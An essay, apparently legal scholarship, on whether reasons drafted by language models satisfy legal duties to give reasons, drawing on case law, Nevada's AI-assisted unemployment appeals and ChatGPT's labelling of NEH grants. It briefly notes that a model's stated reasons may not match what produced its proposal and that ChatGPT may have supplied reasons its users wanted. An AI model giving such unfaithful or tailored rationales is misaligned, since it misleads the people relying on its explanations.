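# Whether reasons drafted by AI can count as the decision-maker's own

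## What a duty to give reasons demands, and where a model can enter

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on whoever takes a decision to state why. It falls most heavily on public authorities, such as an office that refuses a licence, an agency that stops a benefit or a minister who orders a deportation. They owe their reasons first to the person the decision affects, and through that person to any court that may later review it. Judges and tribunals owe reasons to the parties, above all to the party that loses. Outside public law the duty is less consistent. A doctor must explain a proposed treatment, its risks and its alternatives, because a patient cannot otherwise consent to it. In the United States, federal law requires an employer's health plan to give a member the specific reasons in writing when it refuses a claim.

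Company law usually requires a board to make a judgment and keep a record of it, not to give reasons. Under British law, for example, each director must exercise independent judgment and the company must keep minutes of board meetings, but directors need not publish their reasons for buying a rival or closing a factory. Those reasons become public, if at all, when somebody sues.

Anyone under such a duty can now have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write the text. The user may give it notes to tidy, only an outcome to defend, or the whole file with a request to propose what should happen. The temptation to do this is growing, partly because of the models' own effects. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that they have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.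 The decision-maker (the person or body the law holds answerable, whoever drafted the text) then signs a rationale, a text that presents reasons for a decision, whether or not anyone relied on them. Whether signing it fulfils the duty depends on what the duty requires.

### Where the duty comes from

The main source of the duty to give reasons for American federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that decides a case after a formal hearing must state its findings and conclusions, with "the reasons or basis therefor", on every material issue of fact, law or discretion (govinfo). An agency that makes a general rule must give only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose (Justia). An agency that denies a written application must briefly state its grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one.

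Two provisions of EU law impose a duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016) makes the administration's obligation to give reasons part of every person's right to good administration, alongside the right to a hearing and the right to see one's file. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the EU duty is a useful starting point for decisions that officials take with the help of AI, but leaves a number of aspects unclear.

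A duty to give reasons seems to require more than a bare reference to an AI program's opinion. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, a comparative study that they wrote with contributors from other legal systems, consider a hypothetical Ms Tramp, who wants to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. The authority refuses her because an AI program gave a negative opinion, and it explains nothing further. The contributors on Austria and on EU law both find these reasons inadequate, and the contributor on China says the authority should explain which legal standard she fails and how. In Austria, the authority need not give her the program's source code, but she must be able to understand clearly which factors counted against her. The Estonian contributor suggests that the authority could perhaps do without human reasoning if it showed that the program took all the relevant circumstances into account,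 but Estonia has had no such case yet.

By contrast, English common law, the law that judges have built up case by case, has not traditionally required public authorities to give reasons. In the eighteenth century, according to the New Law Journal, Lord Mansfield advised a new colonial governor never to give reasons, since his judgments would probably be right and his reasons certainly wrong. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) that there is still no general common-law duty to give them. But many statutes impose one, and fairness can require one where no statute does. In *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), quoted at length by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, a planning committee had allowed a football stadium for three thousand spectators on protected Green Belt land, against its own planning officer's advice and without explaining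 why. The Court of Appeal held that the committee had to give reasons. Lord Justice Elias thought that the common law was moving towards generally requiring authorities to give reasons unless they have a proper justification for not doing so.

The leading Canadian authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a dispute over the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. Where the law requires reasons, a reviewing court begins with them and tries to follow the decision-maker's thinking, rather than asking what it would have decided itself. The decision-maker must use those reasons to justify the result to the people it affects, even if the result is defensible.

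### What a language model does when someone asks it for reasons

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, and then train it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes its answer one token at a time, based on the user's request, any documents the user has supplied, and what it has written so far. Current models can work through many steps before they reply. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, calls such a system "merely a next-token predictor". That is a fair description of the mechanism, but it does not settle how good the text will be, and a model's draft may well be better argued than a tired official's. The mechanism does affect what the text is evidence of. If an official asks for reasons to dismiss an appeal, the model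 writes reasons to dismiss it, and if she had asked for reasons to allow it, it would very probably have written those. The model has no information about why she wants to dismiss the appeal beyond what she has typed. Even if it proposed the outcome itself, its stated reasons may not match whatever produced the proposal, and researchers have tested for this mismatch in experiments.

The same process can yield a hallucination, a false statement or invented source that a model presents as real. A made-up case name looks just like a genuine one. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*, recounts a newspaper's discovery that a Quebec judge's decision, written with AI, cited case law that did not exist. Pasquale reports that the staff of two US federal judges used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed fake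 quotations to defendants. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted a hundred suspected or confirmed cases by late October 2026. Developers can reduce hallucinations by having the model first retrieve passages from a chosen database and draw on them as it writes. Nevada's unemployment agency chose this method for its appeals, using a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. Retrieval does not remove errors. The agency had wanted to use the tool since the summer of 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed it until 2026, according to an Associated Press report in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

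### Four purposes, and whether a model's text could serve them

Elias set out the purposes of reason-giving in *Oakley*, and the list in *Vavilov* is much the same. Reasons inform the person affected, make review possible, discipline the decision-maker's thinking, and show respect to the people who have to live with the result. (Elias also mentioned public confidence, which arguably follows from the rest.)

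According to the lawyers' charity Legal Action Group, the most fundamental purpose of a tribunal's reasons is to inform the loser why it decided as it did. The charity notes that the higher tribunal hearing appeals uses the same text, and what suits a lay claimant may not suit a judge. A model could ease that tension by writing a version for each. Under the test the UK Supreme Court applied in *Dover*, reasons may be brief, but they must let a reader understand why the decision-maker decided as they did and what they concluded on the main disputed points. 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)* records that tribunals need not answer every argument. Any competent model can write clearly enough to meet this standard, but a clear text can still be wrong about why the decision came out as it did. If a claimant reads that she lost because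 she missed a deadline, when the official actually disbelieved her, she will spend her appeal arguing about the deadline.

Judicial review raises a similar difficulty, because courts rely on reasons to detect error. In *Doody* (1993), on which the Supreme Court relied in *Dover*, the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum time that prisoners serving life for murder must spend in prison. Lord Mustill pointed out that a prisoner who knew only the facts of the offence and the length of the term had virtually no means of finding out whether the process had gone astray. A model's draft can help by tying each finding to the evidence and each step to a rule, so that a judge can check the reasoning quickly. Yet judges find errors partly because officials reveal them in their own writing. An official who has misread a policy will often write a sentence that shows the misreading. If she asks a model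 for the grounds instead, the model may set out the policy correctly, and the judge will not see the misreading that drove the decision. The risk is then a bad decision with good reasons, the reverse of what Lord Mansfield feared.

If an appeal referee signs a draft that contains an invented fact, the claimant may also have great trouble getting a court to correct it. In the debate over Nevada's tool, experts whom Pasquale cites warned that a state court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

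The third purpose, discipline, fits least well with reasons drafted by a model. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, drafting reasons pushes decision-makers to examine their own thinking more carefully, an effect it called the "discipline of reasons", borrowing another judge's phrase. In *Oakley*, Lord Justice Sales made the point more practically, saying that requiring reasons is a way to ensure that the decision-maker has considered a sensitive matter carefully. This benefit comes from writing the reasons, which is the work the model takes over.

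Reading a draft critically is also a discipline, and perhaps a stricter one than writing a draft for people who write badly and argue well. Elias himself observed that committee members have officers and lawyers to help them formulate their reasons, and he did not suppose that such help made the duty meaningless. Sales worried that a wide duty might deter public-spirited volunteers from serving on councils and slow the planning system down. If a model makes reasons quick to produce, much of that objection falls away, and authorities could give reasons in many cases where they now give none. But some of the discipline may be lost, since it lay partly in the effort of producing the reasons. According to press reports on Nevada that Pasquale quotes, each ruling was expected to take five minutes instead of three hours. How much that matters depends on how much of the three hours was spent thinking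 rather than typing.

Respect is harder to define. Elias spoke of the individual's interest in understanding a decision that affects them, and perhaps accepting it more readily. The Canadian judges added that reasons help to show the parties that someone has considered their arguments. *Vavilov for Administrative Tribunals*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, accordingly advises tribunals to set out the parties' key arguments briefly and explain why they reject the ones they reject. A model will do both, courteously and without leaving anything out. But the reader takes such reasons as a sign that a person weighed what she said, and a model can produce them when no person did.

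*Vavilov* offers a partial test of whether it matters who composed the reasons, because the judges disagreed over whether a reviewing court may fill gaps in an official's reasons. The majority thought this ordinarily inappropriate, while two judges favoured more flexibility. *The Culture of Justification*, a work on that disagreement, argues that the answer depends on why we want reasons: if the point is to respect the dignity of those affected, a court's additions are no substitute. The Federal Court of Appeal later applied the majority's view to a minister who had approved a site without justifying the choice. In a passage quoted in the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Back to Reasons First*, the judges could see how the choice might have been defensible, but held that crafting coherent reasons "is the Minister's job". So in Canada, good reasons from the wrong source are not enough. A model's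 draft is in a somewhat different position, because an official signs it, whereas the minister never signed the court's reasons.

The primary purpose of the duty is disputed. Lord Carnwath, who gave the judgment in *Dover*, treated effective supervision by the courts as central. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* objects that the duty should then arise wherever judicial review is available, which is nearly everywhere, and that openness and fairness to objectors would have justified the same result. If the main purpose is supervision, an accurate and checkable draft largely satisfies the duty, whether a person or a model wrote it. If it is respect or discipline, one has to know what the official did before she signed.

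### Five invented cases

The question arises in practice in Nevada's unemployment appeals. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) explains that the agency turned to AI because it was struggling to deliver appeal decisions on time with limited staff. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the process. Referees hold hearings by video, software transcribes them, and the model compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. The referee verifies the findings and the relevant law, and signs if they agree. According to Pasquale, a referee who disagrees revises the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. Agreeing is therefore quicker for the referee, whatever the merits of the appeal.

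The five invented cases below simplify this situation to one official deciding one benefit appeal. A man lost his benefit because he missed an interview. He says he was ill that day and has sent in a doctor's note. In every case the official dismisses his appeal.

- Case A: she reads the file, sees that the note covers a different week, decides to dismiss on that ground and jots it down. The model only puts her grounds into words.
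- Case B: she decides to dismiss the appeal and asks the model for grounds. It supplies the date on the note. She reads this, accepts it and signs.
- Case C: the model goes through the file first and proposes both the dismissal and the reason. She checks both against the file, agrees and signs.
- Case D: the model proposes both, as in C, and she signs without reading.
- Case E: she dismisses the appeal because she found the man evasive and did not believe him. The model writes that the note covers the wrong week, which is a stronger ground, and she signs that.

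The man could receive an identical letter in all five cases. The date on the note is a real fact and a good reason, and a judge with only the letter and the file could not tell the cases apart. In B and E the ground comes after the decision, and courts in many countries are wary of such reasons. In D it comes before she signs, but she is never aware of it. Real officials will often fall between the cases. One who skims the draft and checks a single date is somewhere between C and D, and may not be sure herself how close she is to either.

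## Reasons that support a decision and reasons that led to it

The man gets the same letter in all five cases, and the ground it gives is a good one. The cases differ in how that ground relates to what the official did. Philosophers of action call a consideration that supports a decision a justifying reason, whether or not it moved the decision-maker. They call a consideration that did move the decision-maker a motivating reason. One consideration can be both. If a landlord turns away an applicant because her references are bad, and they are, the reason he acts on also supports his refusal. If he turns her away because of her accent and never opens the references, they still support the refusal but played no part in his decision.

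An official who tells a language model to defend a decision gets justifying reasons, since the model has no information about her motive unless she types it in, as in case A. Readers can't tell this from the draft's wording, because English uses the same "because" for both kinds of reason. "We dismissed your appeal because the note covers a different week" may report what decided the appeal for her, or only state a fact that would have been enough to decide it. Anyone who receives the letter will take the sentence as a report of what decided the appeal.

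The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe draws a related distinction in *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* (2019), an article on how courts can review automated decisions in the public sector. She separates explaining how an authority made a decision from giving reasons why. An explanation of how might cover the program, the data, the prompt and the order of the steps without telling a claimant which fact counted against him. Reasons why would tell him that, but he would have to trust that they match what happened. When an official works alone, the reasons usually match the steps closely, because the person who writes the reasons also went through the steps. When a model does the drafting, the reasons are in the letter and the steps are in a chat log, which the official may not have kept.

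### Which kind the law requires

The American rule that a court must judge an agency's order by the grounds on which the agency acted goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had refused to let the managers of a utility holding company convert preferred shares, bought during the company's reorganisation, into shares in the new company. It relied on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court held that those rules did not support the refusal. In court the Commission also defended its order by citing its long experience of such reorganisations. The justices declined to uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when making the order.

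They also explained why agencies differ from lower courts. An appeal court may uphold a judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason. But an agency's order may depend on a policy judgment that Congress gave to the agency alone, and a court that supplied the missing ground would be making that judgment itself. So the case went back to the Commission, which issued the same order again, this time on the basis of its experience. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947.

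The Supreme Court applied the rule to a change of policy in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, on the grounds that most manufacturers would fit belts that drivers could detach, so the requirement might save few lives. It had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. In court, defenders of the cancellation raised several objections to airbags. Some may have been good, but the justices refused to consider them because the agency had not relied on them.

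Both cases concern who gave the reason and when. Neither required the court to find out what the officials privately cared about, and an agency that published an adequate reason on the day it acted would probably have met the standard in both. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) went further. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

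The Supreme Court held that the evidence in front of Ross would have supported adding the question. It still sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the voting-rights reason appeared to be contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the duty to explain exists so that agencies offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". Ross had given a reason that could justify the decision, but it did not appear to be the reason he made it. The government then dropped the question.

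Roberts kept the holding narrow. Officials often have several reasons for a decision, including political ones, and a court may not reject the stated reason merely because they had others. Judges also may not normally inquire into officials' motives without strong signs of bad faith. American law therefore requires a reason that the agency itself gave when it made the decision and that is not a sham, but it does not require a complete account of the officials' thinking.

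German law comes closer to explicitly requiring the motivating reason. Under section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a written decision must include the main factual and legal grounds that moved the authority to make it (*bewogen haben*, literally "have moved"). If the authority had discretion, the statement should also give the considerations it started from. The Social Code uses the same verb for decisions about benefits, so the man in the five cases would have the same protection in Germany. An authority that honestly states a bad ground has complied with section 39, so if it loses, that will be because the ground was bad.

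Section 39 itself does not require reasons for decisions that an authority issues in large numbers or with automatic equipment, unless the circumstances call for them. German law also gives authorities much more room than the American *Chenery* rule to defend a decision whose stated reasons were missing or wrong. Section 45 lets an authority supply missing reasons while the case is before the courts, up to the end of the last stage that deals with facts. Where the law allows only one outcome, German courts generally uphold a correct decision even if the letter gave the wrong ground for it.

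### The grants that ChatGPT labelled

In a dispute over American research grants, one court got an unusually full view of how a model's reasons can enter a decision. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and teaching. In the first days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the agency had already awarded, worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and a group of individual writers and academics sued. The trial judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026) and spent much of its 143 pages establishing who had decided what, and on what grounds.

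In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed four years of awards and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI and related subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the President's executive office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before. They read the short descriptions in the staff's spreadsheet but not the applications.

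Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "not applicable." He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He never defined DEI for ChatGPT, and he admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

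The results went into spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale". The restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany counted as DEI because it would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. A whaling museum counted because it planned an "inclusive and impactful experience" around a whale skeleton. For a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, ChatGPT answered yes, then only summarised the project. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for one that brought together veterans in West Texas, on the ground that the Texan project "focuses on veterans".

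McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is conjecture, and the prompt allowed ChatGPT to answer no, which it sometimes did. The words "relate at all" may explain as much, since they fit nearly any project about history or culture, as she also pointed out.

The power to award NEH grants belongs by statute to the agency's chairman, who must first hear from a council of private citizens. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, received the finished lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written rationales in them. He later testified that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for choosing which grants to end, and he agreed that some of the rationales made no sense when lawyers showed him examples. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale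 showed no DEI component, while conceding that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

The grantees saw none of the rationales. According to the notice dated 1 April, their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. The notice also contained an accusation that they had materially failed to comply with the grant's terms, although DOGE had not examined whether anyone had. So nobody had applied the reasons in the letters to the individual grants. The spreadsheets did contain a reason for each flagged grant, but a program had written many of these from a few lines of description.

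### How the court found out, and what it decided

The duty to give a reasoned explanation mattered at an earlier stage of the case. The government had first handed over 27 documents, all from NEH, as the complete record of the decision. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that they were not the whole record on which a court must review an agency's action. They did not show how anyone had chosen the grants, who had applied the criteria or what information those people had looked at. She relied on *State Farm*, and on the rule that a court must judge an agency's action on the basis the agency invoked, not on reasons supplied afterwards. The missing items included a spreadsheet that several offices could edit together and that had been the main tool of the review, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

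In January 2026 the government produced roughly 3,700 more documents. It withheld 96 as privileged, but the judge ordered it to hand those over too. The new documents revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT for the first time. In her May judgment she linked the need for them to *Department of Commerce*, because without them she could not have determined whether the government had acted on its stated justifications. In Cobbe's terms, the court had to learn how the decision was made before it could tell whether the reasons why were true.

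The May judgment rests on three other grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the government ended grants for the viewpoint it saw in them and for their association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because the government used race, sex, religion and similar characteristics to select grants for cancellation. Finally, Congress had not authorized DOGE to cancel NEH grants. McMahon left the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act undecided because recent emergency orders of the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a court like hers could hear such claims about grants, and because the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on the other grounds. The judgment therefore does not establish that reasons written by ChatGPT breach a duty to give reasons, or that officials may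 not use the program.

It does show, though, how much can depend on the motivating reason. The government argued that the court would have to go through the grants one by one to see which really concerned DEI. McMahon answered that the label's accuracy did not matter, because any grant given the label would be cancelled. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which a police officer's superiors had demoted him because they wrongly believed that he was campaigning for the mayor's opponent. The Supreme Court let him sue because their reason for demoting him was what mattered. By McMahon's count, the government had flagged 1,057 grants as DEI and ended them on that basis alone. She found that it had ended the other cancelled grants, which had no DEI label, as "Biden grants".

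The government also argued that any discrimination had been ChatGPT's doing. The judge rejected this defence under both the First and the Fifth Amendment. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and Fox had copied the rationales word for word into the lists the government then worked from. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Under questioning he had also defended particular labels. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre was DEI, explaining, "It's focused on a singular race." The massacre was an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. The judge found that Fox had endorsed and adopted the program's race-based classifications, which made them "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

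The two pieces of evidence do different work. Fox's answers under questioning came months after the cancellations, and they show that he was willing to defend the label by then. They do not show that he had thought about it in April 2025. The copying is better evidence of what happened at the time, and it suggests that he probably did not think about most of the labels at all. That was enough to make the government answerable for them. It would be a mistake to infer that copying a model's rationale also satisfies a duty to give reasons. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it must pay the rent, and nobody concludes from this that she considered the terms. The judgment itself contains a warning against the inference, since McMahon did not accept that McDonald's name on the notices made the decision his. She called it a "fig leaf". (Officials have long signed texts that other people drafted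 for them, and the law on that practice has its own history.)

She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. NEH can still act on lawful and individual grounds, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission could try again after 1943. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The scholarly associations had a separate appeal before the same court, but it concerned the closing of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

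### Cases B and E

In case E the official dismissed the appeal because she did not believe the man, but the letter gives the date on the doctor's note as the reason. This clearly breaches the German wording, because the date was not why she dismissed the appeal. *Chenery* and *State Farm* might not apply, because she had the power to decide and gave the ground in the decision itself, not in a lawyer's later brief. She had made up her mind before the model wrote anything, but the decision took legal effect only when the letter went out, and courts usually use that date to judge whether a reason came too late. *Department of Commerce* fits better, since she stated one reason and acted on another.

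She would probably be surprised by the comparison with Ross, because his staff looked for a pretext and she only asked for help with a letter. But the letter gives a different reason from hers, though she may well feel that the model found a better way of putting what she already thought. She thought the man was lying, and the letter's reason is about a date. If his doctor corrected the note, she would still believe he was lying, and that belief may affect his next claim.

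She could point out that both reasons were present by the time she signed. Roberts allowed officials to have unstated reasons, and the date may have become one of hers once she saw it in the draft. American courts have a way of handling decisions made for more than one reason in free speech cases. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher, partly for telephoning a radio station about a memo on staff dress and partly for making obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court let the board try to show that it would have made the same decision without the telephone call.

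Here too, we can ask whether she would still have dismissed the man's appeal over the date if she had believed him, or whether she would have assumed that the surgery had made a mistake and telephoned to check. If she would have telephoned, the date played no part in her decision, and the letter misleads him about why he lost. If she would have dismissed the appeal anyway, the letter has the smaller fault of leaving out one of two sufficient reasons.

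Case B is harder to judge, because we know only that she had decided to dismiss and then asked for grounds. She may have noticed something wrong with the note without being able to say what it was, in which case the model's draft states the reason she already had. She may have had only a hunch, or a backlog and a habit of dismissing. The answer then depends on what she would have done if the draft had given only weak grounds. If she would have changed her mind, then when she signs, her decision depends on the date, and it seems fair to say that she acted on it. If she would have rephrased the request until she got something usable, the date is merely the first ground that served, and a model asked to find grounds for dismissal will rarely fail to produce any.

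The NEH grants show how hard this question can be to answer for real officials. McMahon found that the DEI label was the sole basis for ending 1,057 grants, and Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep. But hundreds of grants without the label were ended too, and only about 40 awards from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and of Einstein. McDonald had understood the aim to be a "clean slate". If ChatGPT had answered no for the whaling museum, the museum might well have lost its grant anyway. On that view, some of the rationales did little to bring about the decisions they accompanied. The judge did not need to settle this because she held both ways of choosing unconstitutional, but a court that had to decide whether the rationales were the true reasons would have needed to.

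It would also have needed the prompts. Fox's prompts survived in a spreadsheet, and a court ordered the government to produce thousands of documents. No one will order that for a single benefit appeal. If the official in case B keeps a copy of her request, a reviewer can at least see whether she asked "is this note adequate?" or "give me grounds to dismiss". If she doesn't keep one, and the reviewing court looks only at the finished letter, as some courts do, B and E will both pass.

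### Whether a sound reason should be enough

A sceptic may ask why the official's motive should matter to the man. His note covers the wrong week, so if the rules require proof of illness for the day of the interview, he loses regardless of what the official thought of his manner. Sending the case back because her motive was wrong would take everyone several more months, and he would then lose again. The managers in *Chenery* won in 1943 but lost over the same order in 1947. Motives are also hard to establish, and the members of a committee of nine may not share one. Nobody rejects a mathematical proof because its author guessed the theorem before finding the argument. Many conscientious judges say they work in roughly the same way, starting with a hunch and testing it by trying to write it up.

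The comparison with proof largely holds where the law leaves only one possible outcome, and German courts in effect accept it in such cases. It fails elsewhere, because a proof excludes the opposite conclusion and most contested decisions leave room for judgment. The official may have power to accept a corrected note or overlook a single missed interview, and the same file may support respectable reasons both for doing so and for refusing. A model will write either set on request. A sound rationale then shows that the dismissal was open to her, but not that she considered the alternative, and the law gave that choice to her rather than to the model. This makes the second *Chenery* order look less pointless, because the Commission had to consider policy grounds that it had not relied on the first time, and it might have reached a different conclusion.

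The objection is also weaker now that AI has made it easier to hide bad reasons behind sound ones. Suppose Fox had asked ChatGPT for a neutral criticism of each grant, such as a thin budget, an overlap with an earlier project or a doubtful timetable. He could have had more than 1,400 criticisms in an afternoon, most of them plausible and a fair number true. If sound reasons were enough regardless of their origin, the grantees he had picked for their subject matter could have complained only about DOGE's lack of authority, not about the choice. An agency could always have assigned staff to invent pretexts, but that took weeks, and some of the staff would have objected or talked. In speech cases, the rule in *Mt. Healthy* blocks this by requiring the government to show that the respectable reason would have led to the same result, not merely that it was available.

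Stated reasons also apply to later claimants. If the man lost because of a wrong date, then another claimant with a wrong date should lose too, even one the official finds honest and likeable. In case E she might approve that claimant's claim. Someone who read a year of her letters would learn a rule about doctors' notes that she does not follow, and neither her manager nor the claimants' advisers could discover the rule about demeanour that she actually applies. The mismatch is visible only across a run of decisions, such as the two veterans' projects side by side in Fox's spreadsheet.

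This reply is weaker against some versions of case B. In one, the official reads the model's point about the date, checks it, and would from then on apply it to every claimant, whatever her first impression of them. Her letters would be a reliable guide to her later decisions, and she would have let the man's appeal succeed if the date had been right. It is hard to say what he has lost because she came to the reason late and got it from a machine.

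## Signing a text that somebody else wrote

Losing parties complained about judges using other people's reasons long before AI could draft them. At the end of a trial, judges often invite each side to submit its argument in writing, and a judge who agrees with one side can copy its wording into the judgment. The loser then receives a judgment that consists largely of the opponent's case, and asks an appeal court to set it aside because the judge never really decided anything. Appeal courts have therefore had to work out when a decision still belongs to the person who signed it, despite adoption (taking over a text that someone or something else wrote and issuing it as one's own).

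### Judges who copied one side's argument

In 2001 Monica Cojocaru's uterus ruptured at a hospital in British Columbia, and her son Eric suffered permanent brain damage. After a thirty-day trial, Justice Joel Groves found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors negligent and awarded $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he took 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the family's closing submissions, without saying so. He wrote forty himself, and the other seven combined the two. A majority of the province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because they were not satisfied that he had reached his own conclusions.

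The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), unanimously reversed that order. Both sides agreed that the text explained the result, so Chief Justice McLachlin treated the complaint as one about procedural fairness. Canadian law presumes that judges do what they have sworn to do. A party who wants to rebut that presumption needs cogent evidence that would persuade a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances that the judge never really considered the case, or did not decide it independently and impartially.

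Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reprints passages in which she gives examples of such evidence. In one, a judge issues a decision before the submissions on an important issue arrive. In another, somebody overhears a judge saying that a party will win whatever the evidence. Extensive copying is also evidence, but it is not enough by itself. Failing to name the source counts for very little, since a judge can acknowledge a passage without having thought about it. A line at the foot of a letter disclosing that AI helped to write it presumably also shows little about whether the signer thought about the contents.

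Groves showed signs of his own thinking by rejecting some of the family's submissions, stating his final conclusions in his own words and changing the amount of damages they had asked for. But a judge who thinks a case through himself can still decide most of it wrongly. The Supreme Court cleared four of the five defendants, mostly because the evidence did not show that their alleged failings had caused the injury.

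English judges dealt with a more extreme example in the same month. A father and son from Dublin, the Crinions, had lost more than €2 million on contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, and their broker, IG Markets, sued them. The trial judge edited the closing argument that the broker's barrister had sent him as a Word file and issued the result as his judgment. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) reports that 94 per cent of the content came from the barrister, and according to Further or Alternatively's *Do easy cases make bad law?* (2013) the file still listed the barrister as its author.

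The Court of Appeal called this thoroughly bad practice. Lord Justice Underhill had never seen a judge base an entire judgment on one side's submissions in this way, and Sir Stephen Sedley thought it neglected the main function of a reasoned judgment, which is to explain to the losers why they lost. But the court dismissed the appeal because the 6 per cent of the judgment not taken from those submissions contained just enough to show that the trial judge had considered both sides.

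The leading American case began when Bessemer City in North Carolina passed over a woman, Phyllis Anderson, for the job of running its recreation programme. The trial judge sent the parties a short memorandum saying that she had won and why, and asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings along those lines. The city objected to the draft at length, and the judge's final findings differed from it considerably. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. But it pointed out that the judge in this case had set the framework and had not accepted the lawyer's text uncritically.

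Higher courts did set aside judges' rulings in other American cases, and LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects many of the passages. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), a judge in Maine asked only the winner's lawyer for findings and gave him no indication of the reasons for the decision. The evidence was long and conflicting, so the state's highest court thought it highly unlikely that the lawyer had guessed the judge's view of it, and sent the case back. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to accept an opinion that the judge had copied from the winning side. The court distinguished opinions from findings of fact, and held that an opinion is proof to the parties that the judge "actively wrestled with their claims and arguments".

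Some of the evidence in these cases is very slight. One federal judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of a party's brief, including its typing errors. That party pointed out some 94 places where he had changed something, and the appeal judges concluded that he had at least read it. In an earlier case, the same appeals court had set aside an order because the judge had not read the findings he signed.

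This check works less well when the text comes from a language model. The Crinions could prove the copying because the barrister had given them the same document. Sedley observed that information technology had made it "embarrassingly easy" to demonstrate what the judge had done. A claimant who suspects that an official has signed a model's text has nothing to compare it with, unless he can get the official's chat log. A model can also supply the traces that saved Groves. If an official asks for a balanced letter, the model will probably write one that rejects one of her department's weaker points and restates the conclusion in fresh words, and nobody reading it can tell whose judgment those choices reflect.

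### Clerks, civil servants and contractors

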